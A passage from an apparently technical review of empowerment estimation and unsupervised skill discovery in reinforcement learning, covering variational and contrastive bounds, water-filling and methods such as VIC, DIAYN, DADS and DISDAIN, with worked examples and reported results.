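$$\omega(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad u(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\ln q(a\mid s',s)],\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a e^{\beta u(s,a)}$$

Sequences that the decoder identifies easily get more probability. The parameter $\beta$ comes from a limit that Mohamed and Rezende put on the entropy of the source. Without a limit, the optimisation can diverge, for example by spreading continuous actions ever more widely. At $\beta=1$, the formula maximises the plain bound. The resulting estimate of empowerment is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$.

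In the example, with the correct decoder and $\beta=1$, A gets a weight of 0.75 and B gets 0.5. The sum is 1.25, so B has probability $0.5/1.25=0.4$ and the empowerment is $\log_2 1.25=0.322$ bits. Both match the values from Blahut–Arimoto because, as Mohamed and Rezende show, alternating between updating the decoder and updating the source is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm when the decoder is exact in every round.

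The trouble is that $Z(s)$ is a sum over all action sequences, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mohamed and Rezende therefore train two more networks. One, $h(a\mid s)$, is a probability distribution that is easy to sample from. The other gives a single number, $\psi(s)$. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of

$$\beta\ln q(a\mid s',s)\approx \ln h(a\mid s)+\psi(s)$$

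The probabilities in $h$ must add up to 1, so $\psi(s)$ has to account for $\ln Z(s)$. After training, $\psi(s)/\beta$ approximates the empowerment of $s$, and computing it takes one pass through a network.

Mohamed and Rezende tested the method in rooms and mazes with at most 400 states, where they could also compute exact values with Blahut–Arimoto. Their networks received only $20\times20$ images, and the horizon was five steps. The estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values: the middle of a large room, the middle of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world with two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 but $R^2$ was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates had the right pattern but were somewhat off in scale or level. Such errors matter little to an agent that only has to identify the best neighbouring state.

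Each update takes little computation, and the amount grows linearly with the horizon and the number of actions. We can't infer from this how much experience the agent needs before the decoder works well. Comparing the estimates with exact values also provides little evidence about harder worlds, since exact values are available only for easy ones.

### Learning through a model

Mohamed and Rezende avoided learning a model of the world because accurate models were hard to learn. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, point out a drawback. If training treats the recorded actions and outcomes as fixed, the source can change only the entropy term of the bound, so it would become as random as possible. Mohamed and Rezende use the squared-error step above to tie the source to the decoder.

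Karl and colleagues instead use a differentiable model, meaning they can compute how a small change in the action would change the predicted next state. The training signal can then pass from the decoder's guess back through the predicted state to the action that caused it, so the source learns which actions lead to recognisable outcomes. If the equations of motion are unknown, the method first learns a model from recorded observations and actions.

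To save computation, Karl and colleagues mostly added up one-step empowerment along the agent's path instead of estimating empowerment over many steps. In a box with a single ball, agents trained on this sum and agents trained on 10-step empowerment kept the ball in very similar places. Belikov gives an example where the shortcut fails completely. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and then sees 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. Neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so the one-step values are zero, but the two choices together carry 1 bit.

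### Treating the world as a linear channel

For one kind of continuous world, nobody has to learn a decoder, because information theory already has an exact formula. Suppose that the next state is

$$s'=g\,a+\text{noise}$$

where $g$ is the gain, or how far the state moves per unit of action. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with variance $N$, and the agent's actions have an average power, or mean square, of at most $P$. The best source is also Gaussian, which gives the outcome a variance of $g^2P+N$. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from that of the outcome leaves

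$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{g^2P}{N}\Big)$$

With $P=1$ and $N=0.01$, a gain of 1 gives $\frac12\log_2 101=3.33$ bits, and a gain of 2 gives $\frac12\log_2 401=4.32$ bits. When the noise is this small, doubling the gain adds almost 1 bit because the agent can reach about twice as many distinguishable positions.

With several dimensions, $g$ becomes a matrix $G$. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, finds independent directions in which the actions move the state, each with its own gain $g_i$. The agent then has to share its power among them:

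$$C=\max_{p_i\ge0,\ \sum_i p_i=P}\ \sum_i\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{g_i^2p_i}{N}\Big)$$

The solution is known as water-filling. Each direction is like a section of a tank whose floor has height $N/g_i^2$, so the floor is lower where the gain is higher. The agent pours in its power like water, and it settles at a common level $w$:

$$p_i=\max\!\Big(0,\ w-\frac{N}{g_i^2}\Big)$$

For gains of 2 and 1 and a total power of 1, the result depends on the noise:

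| Noise variance | Power in direction with gain 2 | Power in direction with gain 1 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 6.66 bits |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.17 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 bits |

The agent uses both directions almost equally when there is little noise, but it is better off using only the stronger one when there is a lot.

The formula makes sense only with noise and a limit on power. As Belikov notes, without noise an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single action, and without a power limit it could raise its score by acting on a larger scale. In a deterministic world, the designer therefore has to add noise. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that the choice of variance doesn't affect which states score highest, because it lowers every score by the same amount. This argument leaves the noise out of the outcome's entropy, so it holds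 only when the noise is small. For example, a state with two directions of gain 1 scores higher than a state with a single direction of gain 3 when $N=0.01$ (5.67 bits to 4.91), but lower when $N=1$ (0.58 bits to 1.66).

Most real systems are nonlinear, but many are nearly linear over small changes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the path that a system would follow if the agent did nothing, then uses the equations of motion to calculate how much a small push at each moment would shift the final state. These sensitivities form the matrix $G$, from which water-filling gives an estimate of the agent's influence. For a pendulum with a half-second horizon and one-millisecond steps, there are 500 actions to choose. Even with only two possible pushes per step, enumeration would involve $2^{500}$ sequences, while the linear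 method needs one matrix with 500 columns. The estimate converged as the steps were made shorter. The resulting scores were good enough to bring the pendulum upright with a motor about a tenth as strong as gravity's greatest pull on it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, learn the matrix from experience instead. Their method, Latent-GCE, uses networks to compress observations and action sequences into short lists of numbers. Training adjusts the networks until a matrix, which depends on the starting state, predicts the compressed final state from the compressed actions. Both papers write the capacity formula with singular values where it needs their squares. On a pendulum shown only as $64\times64$ images, the estimates came close to those computed from the equations of motion. Mohamed and Rezende's method, which had done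 well in rooms, failed to give the upright position a high score. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, which is true only if the compressed final state is a linear function of the compressed actions plus Gaussian noise.

Weak control is also a serious assumption. If a heavy box moves only when the agent pushes hard, a calculation based on small pushes will miss the agent's influence over it. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) partly fixes this by calculating the sensitivities around a planned sequence of actions instead of around doing nothing. Because the method searches over plans, it can consider forceful ones.

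### Picking the real outcome from a line-up

Contrastive methods train a network to tell real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones. In InfoNCE, the most common version, the network sees an action and $N$ candidate outcomes, one of which really followed. It gives each candidate a score $f(a,s')$. The loss is the average of

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(a_i,s'_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(a_i,s'_j)}}$$

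which is small when the real outcome gets a much higher score than the others. The network doesn't have to model the probability of an image or an action sequence, only to compare candidates. The mutual information is then at least $\log N$ minus the loss.

Since the loss can't be negative, the estimate can't exceed $\log N$. With 512 candidates, it is at most 9 bits, however much influence the agent has.

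The choice of wrong candidates also matters. The easy way is to take them from other moments in the agent's experience, but Belikov shows that this measures something else:

$$I(S,A;S')=I(S;S')+I(A;S'\mid S)$$

Influence is the information an agent's actions give about the outcome once the starting state is known. A network trained to pick the real outcome from a set of candidates can overestimate influence if the candidates come from different starting states. Suppose an agent with broken controls starts in one of eight locked rooms. The network can pick out the real outcome by matching the room, so the estimate can reach 3 bits even though the agent can't do anything. To prevent this, all the candidates should start from the same state.

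In most worlds an agent can't return to the same state to try other actions. *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (2018) instead predicts the next states those actions would lead to with a learned model, and uses a related contrastive method called MINE. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) trains two scoring networks, one that takes the state and action as input and one that takes only the state. Comparing their scores removes what the state alone predicts, and a third network learns to output the result directly for any state. Because the method works from recorded data, it covers only the actions that the recorded agent tended to take. It therefore measures the effective empowerment of that agent's behaviour, which may be well below what the state allows.

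### Comparing many sets of skills

Empowerment is the maximum information that any source can send, so estimating it also requires a search over sources. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) explain in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* that when the source is a set of skills, a decoder trained on one set gives a loose bound for another. Each candidate set therefore needs its own decoder, which takes many trials to train. Their earlier method, Skillset Empowerment, compares potentially thousands of slightly different policies before each update, which is feasible only with a simulator.

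Latent-Predictive Empowerment (LPE) replaces most of these trials with predictions in a compressed form. One network predicts a short code $\ell$ from the starting state and the planned actions. Another computes a code from the state $s_n$ that the agent reaches. The objective is

$$I(Z;L)-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\ell\mid a)\,\|\,p(\ell\mid s_n))\big]$$

where $Z$ selects the skill and $L$ is the predicted code. The first term is high when different skills have different codes. By itself it would count north-then-east and east-then-north as two skills, even though they end in the same cell. The second term corrects this, because a single final state can't match two different codes. Stored experience supplies most of the real outcomes that the second term needs. Levy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same skills maximise this objective and the true mutual information.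 They add that the conditions are less realistic for large sets of skills.

They compared LPE with Skillset Empowerment, which had the true simulator, and with a version of it that learned to predict codes by a standard method. In the "four rooms" world, each action ends with a jump to the matching spot in a randomly chosen room. In the "QR code" world, every pixel of the background changes after each action. These are the average amounts of information (converted from nats, where 1 nat is 1.44 bits):

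| World | LPE | True simulator | Standard learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, moving | 9.4 bits | 7.4 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Four rooms, moving an object too | 12.4 bits | 12.6 bits | 3.5 bits |
| QR code, moving | 6.1 bits | 5.0 bits | 1.2 bits |
| QR code, moving an object too | 9.4 bits | 8.7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Car on a hill | 8.8 bits | 8.8 bits | 6.3 bits |

The 12.4 bits correspond to about 5,400 distinguishable skills. LPE did better than the method with the simulator in three of the worlds, so even the simulator-based figures were not the maximum. Another version that learned a full simulator roughly matched LPE on the car, the only world without randomness, but did badly in the others.

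The underlying state of all these worlds is simple, consisting of little more than the positions of an agent and an object to control. Levy and colleagues kept them simple because both methods train a separate network for every parameter of the policy, which takes many processors. LPE also uses fixed action sequences, so it estimates influence poorly over long horizons. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by the same three authors, *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery With Empowerment*.

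### How much can a sample establish?

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on estimating information from samples. Imagine a method that takes $N$ samples of two variables and reports a figure that is, with 99% confidence, no higher than their mutual information. If the method has to work for any distribution, then with at least 50 samples its figure will almost never exceed

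$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with the mutual information. A million samples can establish at most 47 bits, and establishing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The reason resembles the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. If $N$ samples are all different, there are probably at least around $N^2$ possible values, but we can't tell from the sample whether there are many more. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof that MINE avoids this kind of limit. They conclude that estimates of large amounts of information come without a guarantee, not that they are worthless.

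An agent can exceed the general limit on estimating mutual information from samples because it knows the distribution of its own actions. Suppose it draws one of $2^{100}$ codes with equal probability, and a decoder recovers the code in each of 10,000 fresh trials. $H(A)$ is 100 bits by design, and the trials establish that the decoder rarely fails, so the variational bound is close to 100 bits. The general limit for 10,000 samples is 34 bits. Decoders have this advantage over contrastive methods, which can't use the known entropy in this way. LPE reached 22.9 bits in an eight-dimensional room, and InfoNCE would need at least 8 million candidates to reach the same estimate.

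In practice, the more common problem is that the decoder hasn't learned yet. The bound is then too low, and it is probably lowest in places the agent has seldom visited. An agent that compares states by their estimated influence may therefore prefer familiar states to better ones.

However much data an agent has about the actions it has tried, an untried action might have more influence. If one action sequence in a million opens a door, an agent that samples 10,000 sequences at random has a 99% chance of never seeing it open. Its estimate of its influence can be accurate for every sequence it tried and still omit the rooms beyond the door.

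## How do agents learn a set of skills from an influence objective?

Action sequences are an inefficient way to describe what an agent can do. On an open floor, an agent can take ten steps in almost 10 million different sequences, but they lead to only 221 cells. A fixed sequence also can't adapt when something unexpected happens. In 2016 Gregor and colleagues addressed both problems by replacing the sequence with a code, $z$, which the agent draws at random and keeps until the behaviour ends. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ chooses each action from the current state and the code, so the agent can react to what it observes. Each code selects one skill, and 221 skills would be enough to reach all of those cells.

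The code can be a number from 1 to $N$, a string of bits or a list of real numbers. It has no meaning before training, and no designer assigns codes to behaviours.

Gregor and colleagues tested this in a world similar to the later Windy Bridge, where a narrow corridor leads to an open square with a chessboard floor. The safe moves in the square depend on the colour the agent is standing on. Moves sometimes fail, so a fixed sequence of actions soon leads into a trap, which is why open-loop empowerment is highest in the corridor. The agent with skills learned to move around the square safely because it could check the floor before each step.

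### A reward for making the code recognisable

The variational lower bound works for codes just as it does for action sequences. A decoder $q(z\mid o)$ takes the outcome $o$ and gives a probability to each code that the agent might have drawn. The reward is

$$r=\log_2 q(z\mid o)-\log_2 p(z)$$

where $z$ is the code that the agent really drew and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and outcome, $I(Z;O)$.

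Suppose there are four equally likely skills. Then $p(z)=0.25$, and the second term adds 2 bits to every reward:

| Probability the decoder gives to the right skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits |
| 90% | 1.85 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% (guessing) | 0 |
| 3.3% | −2.91 bits |

The last row shows the case where the decoder assigns 90% probability to a wrong skill and divides the rest equally among the other three. If the decoder always assigns 90% to one skill but picks the right one in only nine of ten trials, the average reward is $0.9\times1.85-0.1\times2.91=1.37$ bits.

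*Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts the average reward, $r$ bits, into an effective number of skills, $2^{r}$. An average of 1.85 bits corresponds to 3.6 skills, and 1.37 bits to 2.6 skills. An average of zero corresponds to one skill, as if all four codes produced the same behaviour.

The ceiling of 2 bits comes from having only four codes, not from the environment. With more codes, an agent in the middle of an open floor could send 3.70 bits in two steps. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that the right number of codes is hard to choose in advance, because it depends on features of the environment that the designer doesn't know.

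### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent draws a code $z$.
2. It acts according to $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ until the skill ends, and records the outcome.
3. The decoder's probability for $z$ gives the reward.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the decoder to give $z$ a higher probability after this outcome. The correct answer is always available, because the agent drew the code itself.
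5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward when it draws $z$ again.

At the start, all the codes produce much the same random behaviour. But suppose the agent happens to end on the left slightly more often with code 3 than with the others, so the decoder learns to give code 3 a probability of 30% there. Going left with code 3 now gives a reward of $\log_2(0.30/0.25)=0.26$ bits. The policy then goes left more often with this code, so the decoder gives code 3 a higher probability there, which raises the reward. With a different random start, another code might have ended up meaning "left".

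Strouse and colleagues describe the loop as a communication game in which the policy sends a message to the decoder, and both do better when the decoder reads it correctly. This should make training more stable than in methods where two networks compete, but the reward still changes whenever the decoder does. Gregor and colleagues found that their algorithm worked with a simple linear model and a small number of codes, but failed with neural networks. They got it to work by holding the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned, then holding the policy fixed while they updated the reward. With continuous codes, only some runs succeeded.

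### What counts as the outcome

The methods that followed use nearly the same loop but differ in what they show the decoder. The choice matters because two skills can differ in one respect and be identical in another. The table gives the information about which of two equally likely skills the agent is using, if its observations show only its position:

| What counts as the outcome | Go to one of two corners | Take one of two routes to the same corner | Walk one lap, clockwise or anticlockwise |
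|---|---|---|---|
| Final state (VIC, 2016) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Every state, taken singly (DIAYN, 2018) | 1 bit after leaving the start | 1 bit on the way, 0 at either end | 0 |
| Whole trajectory (VALOR, 2018) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Next state, given the current one (DADS, 2019) | 1 bit at the first step, then 0 | 1 bit at the first step, then 0 | 1 bit at every step |

On a lap, both skills visit the same positions equally often, so no single position reveals the direction. Two successive positions do.

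### Where the skill ends

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the 2016 method, uses only where a skill ends and sometimes where it began. In the main test of skills with codes, Gregor and colleagues gave an agent on a grid 30 codes. After each step, the agent had a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction, and the skill had a 5% chance of ending. The agent learned to go to a different small area of the grid for each code.

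The paper's larger numbers come from a second algorithm that has no codes. It treats every action as part of the message, and a network given the final observation infers the actions one by one. In a $25\times25$ world with four rooms, the agent's influence after 25 steps was 6.0 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 403 end points. In a $6\times6$ world with three movable blocks, it was 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 outcomes. When the researchers added noise to the four-room world, an agent that observed its surroundings could choose among the equivalent of 46 end points, compared with 5 for an agent that chose its actions in advance. These results support closed-loop control, but they don't show that an agent can learn hundreds of separate codes.

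### Every state on the way

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made three changes that allowed skill learning to work on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, rewards the agent at every step, using a decoder that sees only the current state. It also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. The objective is

$$I(S;Z)+\alpha H(A\mid S,Z)$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ in the experiments. The entropy term isn't a measure of influence. It pushes the skills apart, because an agent that acts randomly near another skill's territory will sometimes wander into it and become hard to identify. On a grid with two skills, the best solution without the entropy term is for each skill to spread itself evenly over its own half. A DIAYN skill can therefore be a region to stay in, whereas a VIC skill is a place to end up.

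The third change is to draw the codes with equal probability throughout training. VIC can instead learn how often to draw each one, as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does to find the best source. That is optimal for a fixed set of behaviours, but here the skills are still being learned. Suppose the decoder gives the right code a probability of 90% for one of four skills and 30% for each of the others. The best probabilities for drawing the codes are then proportional to 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so the agent draws the first code half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The weaker skills get less practice and fall further behind. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the agent learn these probabilities, the effective number of skills fell to about a tenth. In principle, fixing the probabilities loses nothing, since several codes can share one behaviour.

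With fixed probabilities, the term $-\log_2 p(z)$ is a constant, but dropping it can change what the agent learns, because the agent now gets a reward at every step. With four equally likely skills and a decoder that assigns 90% probability to the correct one, the reward per step is 1.85 bits with the constant and −0.15 bits without it. An agent that loses reward at every step does best to end the episode quickly, for example by falling over.

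Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three standard simulated robots. The half cheetah, which has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in many curves, though never in a straight line. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000 on the benchmark's usual reward, which the agent had never received, but a hopper can reach 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. Algorithms trained on that reward score between 1,000 and 3,000.

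*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) repeated the experiment with the original settings, with mixed results. The hopper learned varied ways of hopping, but none of the half cheetah's 50 skills involved running. Instead, the half cheetah held different poses, some of them on its back. Because the decoder could tell these poses apart, they counted as a success by the method's own measure. Many skill-learning methods have this problem.

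### The whole path

*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces VALOR, a method designed to learn skills such as "move in a circle" rather than skills defined by reaching a particular place. VALOR takes 11 evenly spaced snapshots of the trajectory and gives the decoder, a bidirectional recurrent network, only the changes between consecutive snapshots. The decoder therefore can't distinguish between two skills that each hold a different pose throughout. It also doesn't receive the agent's actions. If it did, the agent could signal its code through them without affecting the world.

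Achiam and colleagues also found a way to train with more codes. They start with a few, and whenever the probability the decoder gives the right code reaches about 86%, they increase the number of codes by half and add one. Starting from 8, the number would grow to 13, 20, 31, 47, up to a chosen maximum. This made training faster and more stable. In a simple world with one moving point, the agent learned hundreds of codes that the decoder could distinguish, although the researchers caution that it may only have divided the same behaviours more finely.

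They then compared VALOR with their own versions of VIC and DIAYN, using 64 codes on several simulated robots. All three learned to move at different speeds and in different directions, including on the half cheetah. DIAYN learned fastest, because it gets a reward at every step, but it was more likely to learn to reach a position and stay there. The choice of outcome made less difference on these robots than in the table of laps and corners. One reason may be that robot observations usually include velocities, so even a single state can show which way the robot is going.

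VALOR also learned 64 skills with a simulated hand, including pointing and bringing the thumb and forefinger together. It did badly with a simulated toddler, whose state consists of 335 numbers. After 15,000 rounds of training, it had learned only 40 skills, none of which looked like natural crawling or walking. Achiam and colleagues argue that natural movements are a tiny part of what such a body can do, and that an objective that only makes behaviours distinguishable does not favour them.

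### Each step

The method of Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, turns the decoder round. Instead of inferring the skill from the outcome, their method (DADS) learns a model $q(s'\mid s,z)$ that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction for $L$ other codes drawn at random:

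$$r=\log\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

A step earns a high reward if the model gives it a high probability under the current skill but a low probability under most of the others. The objective therefore favours predictable skills. The half cheetah learned to run in both directions but avoided flips, because their landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk with several different gaits.

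The denominator is an approximation that can overstate influence. In the example with two corners, an agent standing in the left corner has already revealed its skill, so its next step adds no information. But the formula compares that step with what the other skill would do from the same corner, even if that skill never goes there. If the model predicts that the other skill would walk right, the agent can keep earning up to 1 bit per step for standing still.

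An agent with a model of each skill can plan. Sharma and colleagues used two-number codes for the skills and limited the model to the ant's position on the ground. To reach a given place, a planner used the model to simulate different series of skills, and the ant carried out the first skill of the best series before planning again. This brought the ant closer to its goals than planning with a model of individual actions, even when that model had been trained on the test goal. The ant needed no further training. Limiting the model to position helped a lot, but it relied on knowing in advance which part of the state would matter.

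Later methods also base the reward on steps between states. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) turns each state into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, and treats the code as a direction. The agent earns reward when $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ points in that direction, and a contrastive loss trains $\phi$ to make the codes easy to tell apart.

### Three patches and a memory

All these methods work best when the observations show everything that matters. If they don't, the agent needs a memory to act well, and the decoder may need one too. Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019), in *The Journey is the Reward*, use a single recurrent memory for both. At each step the memory combines its previous contents with the new observation:

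$$h_t=f(o_t,h_{t-1})$$

The policy chooses its action from $h_t$ and the code, while the decoder estimates the code from $h_t$ alone. After $T$ steps, the memory is a function of the whole series of observations. Processing data can't add information about where it came from, so

$$I(Z;O_0,\dots,O_T)\ \ge\ I(Z;h_T)\ \ge\ H(Z)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid h_T)]$$

The first inequality holds because the memory can lose information, and the second is the usual variational bound. Increasing the right-hand side therefore trains the policy and the decoder, and also trains the memory to keep the information that identifies the code.

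The experiment uses a simpler reward than the bound. At every step, the agent guesses the code by sampling from the decoder's probabilities, and the reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. With four skills and a decoder that gives the correct code a probability of 90%, the average reward would be 0.9, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. After a correct guess, the agent receives a new code and continues in the same world.

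That world is an image of $9\times9$ pixels containing three $3\times3$ patches. The patches have random patterns and can overlap, which can make their boundaries unclear. At each step, the agent chooses a force for every pixel: up, down, left, right or none. This gives $5^{81}$ joint actions, or about $4\times10^{56}$. A patch moves a short distance only if the forces on it add up to more than a threshold. Random forces mostly cancel, so an untrained agent typically moves nothing and transmits no information until it discovers how to coordinate them.

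Binas and colleagues measured the median number of steps until the agent guessed its code correctly:

| Number of codes | Baseline | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 steps | 3 steps |
| 256 | 179 steps | 9 steps |

Blind guessing once per step would give medians of 11 and 178, so the baseline did no better than chance, but the trained agent clearly did better. However, the number of steps doesn't measure how many bits were sent. A wrong guess only delays the agent, so it can narrow down the possibilities and then guess correctly by chance. The paper doesn't estimate how much information was sent.

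In one recorded run, the images at steps 8 and 16 were identical, with all three patches in the centre, but each came at the end of a different message. A decoder that saw only the final image would have to give the same probabilities both times, so it couldn't reliably get both codes right. The memory still held the movements that led to each image.

This is a good demonstration that memory can make a difference, but it is a single small test. Binas and colleagues didn't train a version with a final-state decoder, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from using the whole trajectory. They also didn't compare their method with VALOR, which had decoded whole trajectories a year earlier. The test didn't include larger images or objects with more complicated behaviour, and the agent never had to use its skills for a task.

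### What skill learning maximises

VIC's objective is the closest of these to effective empowerment. In the test with 30 codes, each skill had the same chance of ending at every step, which is how Ji and colleagues define the later state $S_+$. DIAYN uses all the states of an episode and adds a bonus for randomness. VALOR and the method of Binas and colleagues treat different routes to the same place as different outcomes, as directed information does. DIAYN and DADS give a reward at every step, and their total reward over an episode can far exceed the number of bits in the code.

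None of these methods maximises potential empowerment by itself. Ji and colleagues note that skill-learning methods generally assume a fixed starting state, and the skills they learn are specific to it. Suppose an agent starts every episode in the corner of a grid and can take two steps. With at least six codes, it can learn to reach all six cells within range, which gives it 2.58 bits of empowerment. The centre of the grid would offer 3.70 bits, but the agent gains nothing extra by going there, because the next episode starts in the corner again.

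Božić and colleagues argue that starting each skill where the last one ended, as VIC's original loop does, discourages skills that leave the agent stuck, since later skills would then be impossible to tell apart and would earn less. But this affects the earlier skill only if the learning algorithm gives it credit for later rewards, and in VIC each skill maximises only its own reward. The agent of Binas and colleagues does seem to have learned to protect its future influence. It never pushed a patch out of view, where too few pixels would remain for it to push the patch back, probably because a lost patch would have slowed down every later message.

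*Scaling Empowered Agents* adds a second policy trained to maximise potential empowerment, using the estimate from the skills as its reward. In every training episode, the second policy first takes the agent somewhere, and then a skill starts from there. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, the agent still learned good skills from its usual starting state, but the second policy no longer reliably took a simulated ant to the middle of its arena or a robot gripper to the blocks it could move. The agent had probably practised its skills too little in those places for the estimate to reflect how much influence it could have there.

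## Why do agents sometimes learn trivial skills, and what helps?

An agent can score well on an influence objective while barely moving, like the half cheetah whose 50 skills included poses but no running. This happens for two separate reasons. Mutual information doesn't measure how much skills differ, and a decoder gives little reward in states it has no data on, which discourages exploration.

### A millimetre is as good as ten metres

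Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills that end at two different points. If its sensors are exact, the final state reveals which skill it used, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It doesn't matter whether the points are ten metres apart or a millimetre apart. Noise only sets a minimum distance. If the observed position has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the skills carry this much information:

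| Distance between end points | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.16 bits |
| 2 mm | 0.49 bits |
| 4 mm | 0.91 bits |
| 1 cm | 1.00 bits |
| 10 m | 1.00 bits |

More generally, any reversible transformation $f$ of the states leaves the objective unchanged:

$$I(f(S);Z)=I(S;Z)$$

With exact sensors, an agent would earn the same if its whole world shrank to the size of a coin.

Park, Choi and colleagues explain why this leads to dull behaviour in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022). The objective has infinitely many best solutions, and training tends to find the easiest. A simulated ant can bend its legs into distinct poses long before it can walk in distinct directions. Eysenbach and colleagues' ant had learned to walk in curves with a list of numbered codes. But when the codes were real numbers and the decoder saw the full state, both DIAYN and DADS learned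 only to hold poses.

The usual workaround was to count only differences in the robot's position on the ground, as Sharma and colleagues did with their ant. This produces walking but gives the agent no reason to learn anything else.

Tiny differences are also a poor basis for later tasks. Ji and colleagues proved that high empowerment can be useless when rewards vary smoothly, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports policies and decoders that overfitted to small perturbations.

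### New states pay less

The second weakness comes from the decoder. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) calculated the reward for an agent with $N$ equally likely skills whose decoder has learned everything it can from past experience. A state that only one skill visits gives a reward of up to $\log_2 N$ bits. In a state that no skill has visited, the decoder assigns every skill the same probability, so the reward is zero and the agent gets more reward by staying in familiar states. A real decoder can make this worse, because a confident wrong prediction in a new state gives a negative reward. The agent then avoids that state, and the decoder never gets the data that would correct it.

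Campos and colleagues tested simplified versions of the main methods in a maze of rooms joined by narrow gaps. Most of the skills stayed in the first room. Together they covered no more of the maze than an untrained policy with random weights, so training had only divided the random behaviour among separate skill codes.

Strouse and colleagues point out that a decoder's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Several skills may really visit the same state, in which case the policy should change, or the state may be new, in which case the agent should return to it and collect more data. The ordinary reward does not distinguish between these cases.

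To separate them, their method, DISDAIN, trains $K$ decoders from different random starting points. In familiar states the decoders come to agree, but in new ones they usually differ. The agent earns a bonus for the disagreement:

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the set of probabilities that decoder $i$ gives to the skills. Suppose there are two decoders, and each gives 50% to skill 1 and 50% to skill 2. Both terms are 1 bit, so the bonus is zero. If instead one decoder is certain of skill 1 and the other is certain of skill 2, their average is still 50–50, but neither has any entropy of its own. The bonus is then 1 bit. It fades as the decoders learn.

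Strouse and colleagues first tested the DISDAIN bonus in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner, had 128 codes and took 20 steps with each skill, enough to reach any of 103 cells. Without the bonus, it learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, it learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. These figures come from the better half of 20 runs for each method. Using several decoders without the bonus helped only a little.

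A simple bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well as DISDAIN in the grid. But DISDAIN also increased the effective number of skills in 57 Atari games, where an agent sees images and can't count its visits to each one. Random network distillation, a popular substitute for counting, didn't help at any strength. Strouse and colleagues suggest that it suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the reward for skills changes as the decoder learns.

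DISDAIN makes an agent better at maximising mutual information, but skills that differ by only a millimetre can still maximise it. DISDAIN worked in the four rooms because the first room had too few cells for 128 codes, so the agent could increase its reward only by leaving. With four codes, it could have reached the full 2 bits without leaving the first room. A robot with many joints can hold many recognisable poses while standing in one place, so even a large number of codes might not make it walk.

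### Exploring first

Campos and colleagues took a more drastic approach and separated exploration from skill learning. Their method, EDL, has three stages:

1. Collect states from all over the environment.
2. Train a network to sort these states into groups, one for each code. The network learns $q(s\mid z)$, the probability of each state given the code.
3. Train a policy with the reward $\log q(s\mid z)$, so that each code takes the agent to its own group.

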